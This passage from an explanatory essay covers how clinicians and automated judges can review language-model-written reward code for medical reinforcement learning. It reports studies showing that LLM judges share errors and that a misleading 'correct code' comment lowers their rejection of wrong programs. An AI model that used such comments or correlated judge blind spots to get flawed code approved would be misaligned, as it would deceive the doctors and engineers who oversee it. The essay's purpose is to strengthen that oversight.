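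Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on Pan and colleagues' simulated covid restrictions, insulin and traffic tasks. Each task had two "true" rewards for EARS to recover. They measured success with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (1 is perfect agreement), using 500 simulated trajectories.

EARS was compared with a language model that wrote the whole reward directly. In the table, both methods used the same description of the goals, one that a careful person might write. For EARS, a language model read that description and answered the questions. The last column shows EARS when a formula based on the true reward answered 2,000 questions, with some random errors.

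| True reward | Written directly | EARS, answers from a language model | EARS, answers from a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid: illness, strictness and stability | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes: health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Diabetes: cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The gain on health risk in diabetes is large, although the direct result varied widely over only three runs (standard error 0.29). A more detailed description didn't clearly help direct writing on that task, where the result was 0.21. The hard part seems to be turning a description into numbers, which is also where medR's programs went wrong.

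The other two true rewards had more goals to balance. One added a political cost to the covid task. EARS recovered it fairly well from the formula's answers (0.73) but reached only 0.32 with a language model's answers, even though the model had a very detailed description. The second reward combined speed, safe distances and smooth driving. With the detailed description, EARS scored 0.20 and direct writing 0.17. With the ordinary description, EARS did worse than direct writing, which scored 0.27. These weak results matter because clinical rewards usually involve several competing goals.

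Choosing good features was essential. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the conversation and used the raw measurements as features, the diabetes scores fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. But imagined trajectories worked about as well as real ones. With the same number of answers, EARS matched or beat a method that learned to rank real trajectories, and clearly beat one that learned a reward from them step by step.

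The formula's results are probably inflated. The true rewards apply to real events, not to lists of imagined totals, so the researchers had to fit a translation between the two, and they fitted it on the same trajectories they later used for the test. Answers from a language model don't have this problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also didn't train policies on the learned rewards, because that would have taken too much compute. A high coefficient therefore doesn't show that the best policy under the reward is safe.

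The most important limit is that no person answered any of the questions. Doctors may find it hard to compare patients who could never exist, such as one with normal blood pressure and 60 hours of shock. Answering 2,000 questions at 30 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call for a study with domain experts.

EARS would be a sensible way to divide the labour if it worked with far fewer questions. Doctors could read the features as code, which they seem to do fairly well, and set the weights by choosing between outcomes. But totals leave out the order of events. A patient who recovers and then relapses can have the same totals as one who is sick first and then recovers, so someone would still need to test complete patient stays.

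### Language models as first reviewers

A language model could check all 20 programs before a doctor sees any of them. This would cost little and might catch errors that are tiring for people to look for, such as a comment that doesn't match the number beside it. But a language model also wrote the programs, and a similar model reviewing them may have the same flaws. For example, if the first model treats lower carbon dioxide as always better, the second may too.

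*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of pairs in one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, so the second judge is right on less than half of the pairs the first gets wrong.

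They also estimate how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller open models were equivalent to about 3.5, because their errors were less correlated (about 0.21).

Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from Google alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors within a company, but it too found that accurate models share more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same pattern, and also that models' mistakes are becoming more alike while people rely on them more for oversight.

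Weaker models made more independent errors, which had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. But adding weaker models also adds mistakes. A mixed group of 11 was right on 91.5% of pairs by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

Using a different kind of automated judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, on grading tasks. The two tended to make the same errors, so passing work from one to the other helped little. In one comparison, the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's high-confidence errors.

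None of these studies used reward code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, where they had models judge 2,000 ordinary programs, half of them wrong. They added comments or changed names without changing what the programs did. With the comment "correct code" at the top, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 65% of the wrong Python programs, down from 81%, and GPT-4o rejected 51%, down from 63%. A comment that described the task wrongly had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-4o's acceptance of *correct* Python programs from 85% to 61%. Asking the models to write test cases first didn't eliminate the problem.

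Those models are old, and current ones may be harder to fool. But medR's programs are full of confident comments, some of them wrong, such as the claim that a potassium of 4.2 corresponds to 0.42. It would be prudent to give any reviewer, human or machine, a copy without comments first. A later pass could compare the comments with the calculated scores to find mistakes.

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the language model also writes the measures of success and the function that ranks the candidate reward functions, using data from running them. If the model misinterprets the task, the same error could affect both the rewards and their ranking.

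Many checks don't need a judge. medR's prompt instructed the language model to define every function, make the code run, and keep any one component from overpowering the others. But the printed programs call undefined functions and so don't run, and the sepsis program's treatment penalty overpowers the other components. Running the code is enough to find the undefined functions. A language model is probably more useful for writing tests like these than for judging the code, since a person can check a test's result.

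### Disagreement, deference and amendments

Two doctors will sometimes disagree about a program. If each has the 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity used earlier, and their errors are independent, the rule for combining them makes a big difference:

| Rule | Flawed programs rejected | Sound programs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if either doctor objects | 84% | 64% |
| Reject only if both object | 36% | 96% |

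Replacement reward code is easy to produce, so one reviewer's objection should normally be enough to reject a candidate. Adding a second doctor is likely to help less than it would if the two doctors' judgments were independent, because they share training and textbooks.

When doctors disagree over a number, such as whether a blood pressure target should be 65 or 75, a script can score the test patients with both versions of the code. If both versions rank the patients in the same order, the choice may not matter much. If the order changes, the doctors have a real disagreement about care, and averaging the two numbers would hide it.

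Doctors may also defer to the computer. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians six invented cases with AI advice in one of three formats. The physicians' decisions moved towards the advice, but their quality didn't change significantly. The physicians found it easier to improve on poor advice when the computer presented it directly, with fewer options. The experiment tested treatment decisions, but a high score or a fluent explanation could plausibly influence someone reviewing code in the same way. The safest approach is to hide the score and any language model's verdict until the doctor has written down an opinion.

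Amendments create another problem because the old score applies only to the original program. medR chooses a winner using an ideal point that depends on the best scores in the whole group, so amending one candidate can also affect the others.

An amendment that improves a program may still lower its score. If a doctor cuts the sepsis program's treatment penalty to a sensible level, its competence score could fall, because that score also subtracts the dose. A team that kept only the amendments that raised the score would restore the excessive penalty. When a score falls after an amendment, someone needs to find out why before undoing the amendment.

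Repeated scoring on the same patients also makes the scores less reliable. In the sepsis task, medR has only about 750 patients for choosing rewards. If a team tries ten amendments on those patients and keeps the best scorer, some of the apparent improvement will be luck. The team should save a separate group of patients for one final score, as medR does with its test patients.

### A sequence that a hospital could try

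Together, these steps take little of a doctor's time. The last column shows which steps researchers have tested and which are only proposals.

| Step | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Run every program and drop any that fails | Computer | Ordinary software practice |
| Drop programs below a pass mark on the offline score | Computer | Xu and colleagues ranked programs by score, but didn't test the scores against known flaws |
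| Read the rest in random order, with comments and scores hidden, until three pass | Doctor | Proposal |
| Check tables, plots and totals for invented patients | Doctor, with a script | Proposal |
| Rank about 12 patient stays and compare the order with each program's totals | Doctor, with a script | Tested with reinforcement learning practitioners on toy tasks |
| Amend if necessary, and repeat every check | Doctor and engineer | Proposal |
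| Score the chosen program once on unused patients | Computer | Standard practice, but it can't reveal a flaw in the score itself |

With the figures used above, 12 programs would pass the mark, and a doctor would read four or five of them to find three acceptable ones, which takes about an hour and a half. Because the order is random, the top scorers get no special treatment. The doctor can then use the ranked stays to choose among the three without relying on the offline score. A team with more time could ask a second doctor to repeat the reading independently, which would provide the first real data on how often doctors agree about reward code.
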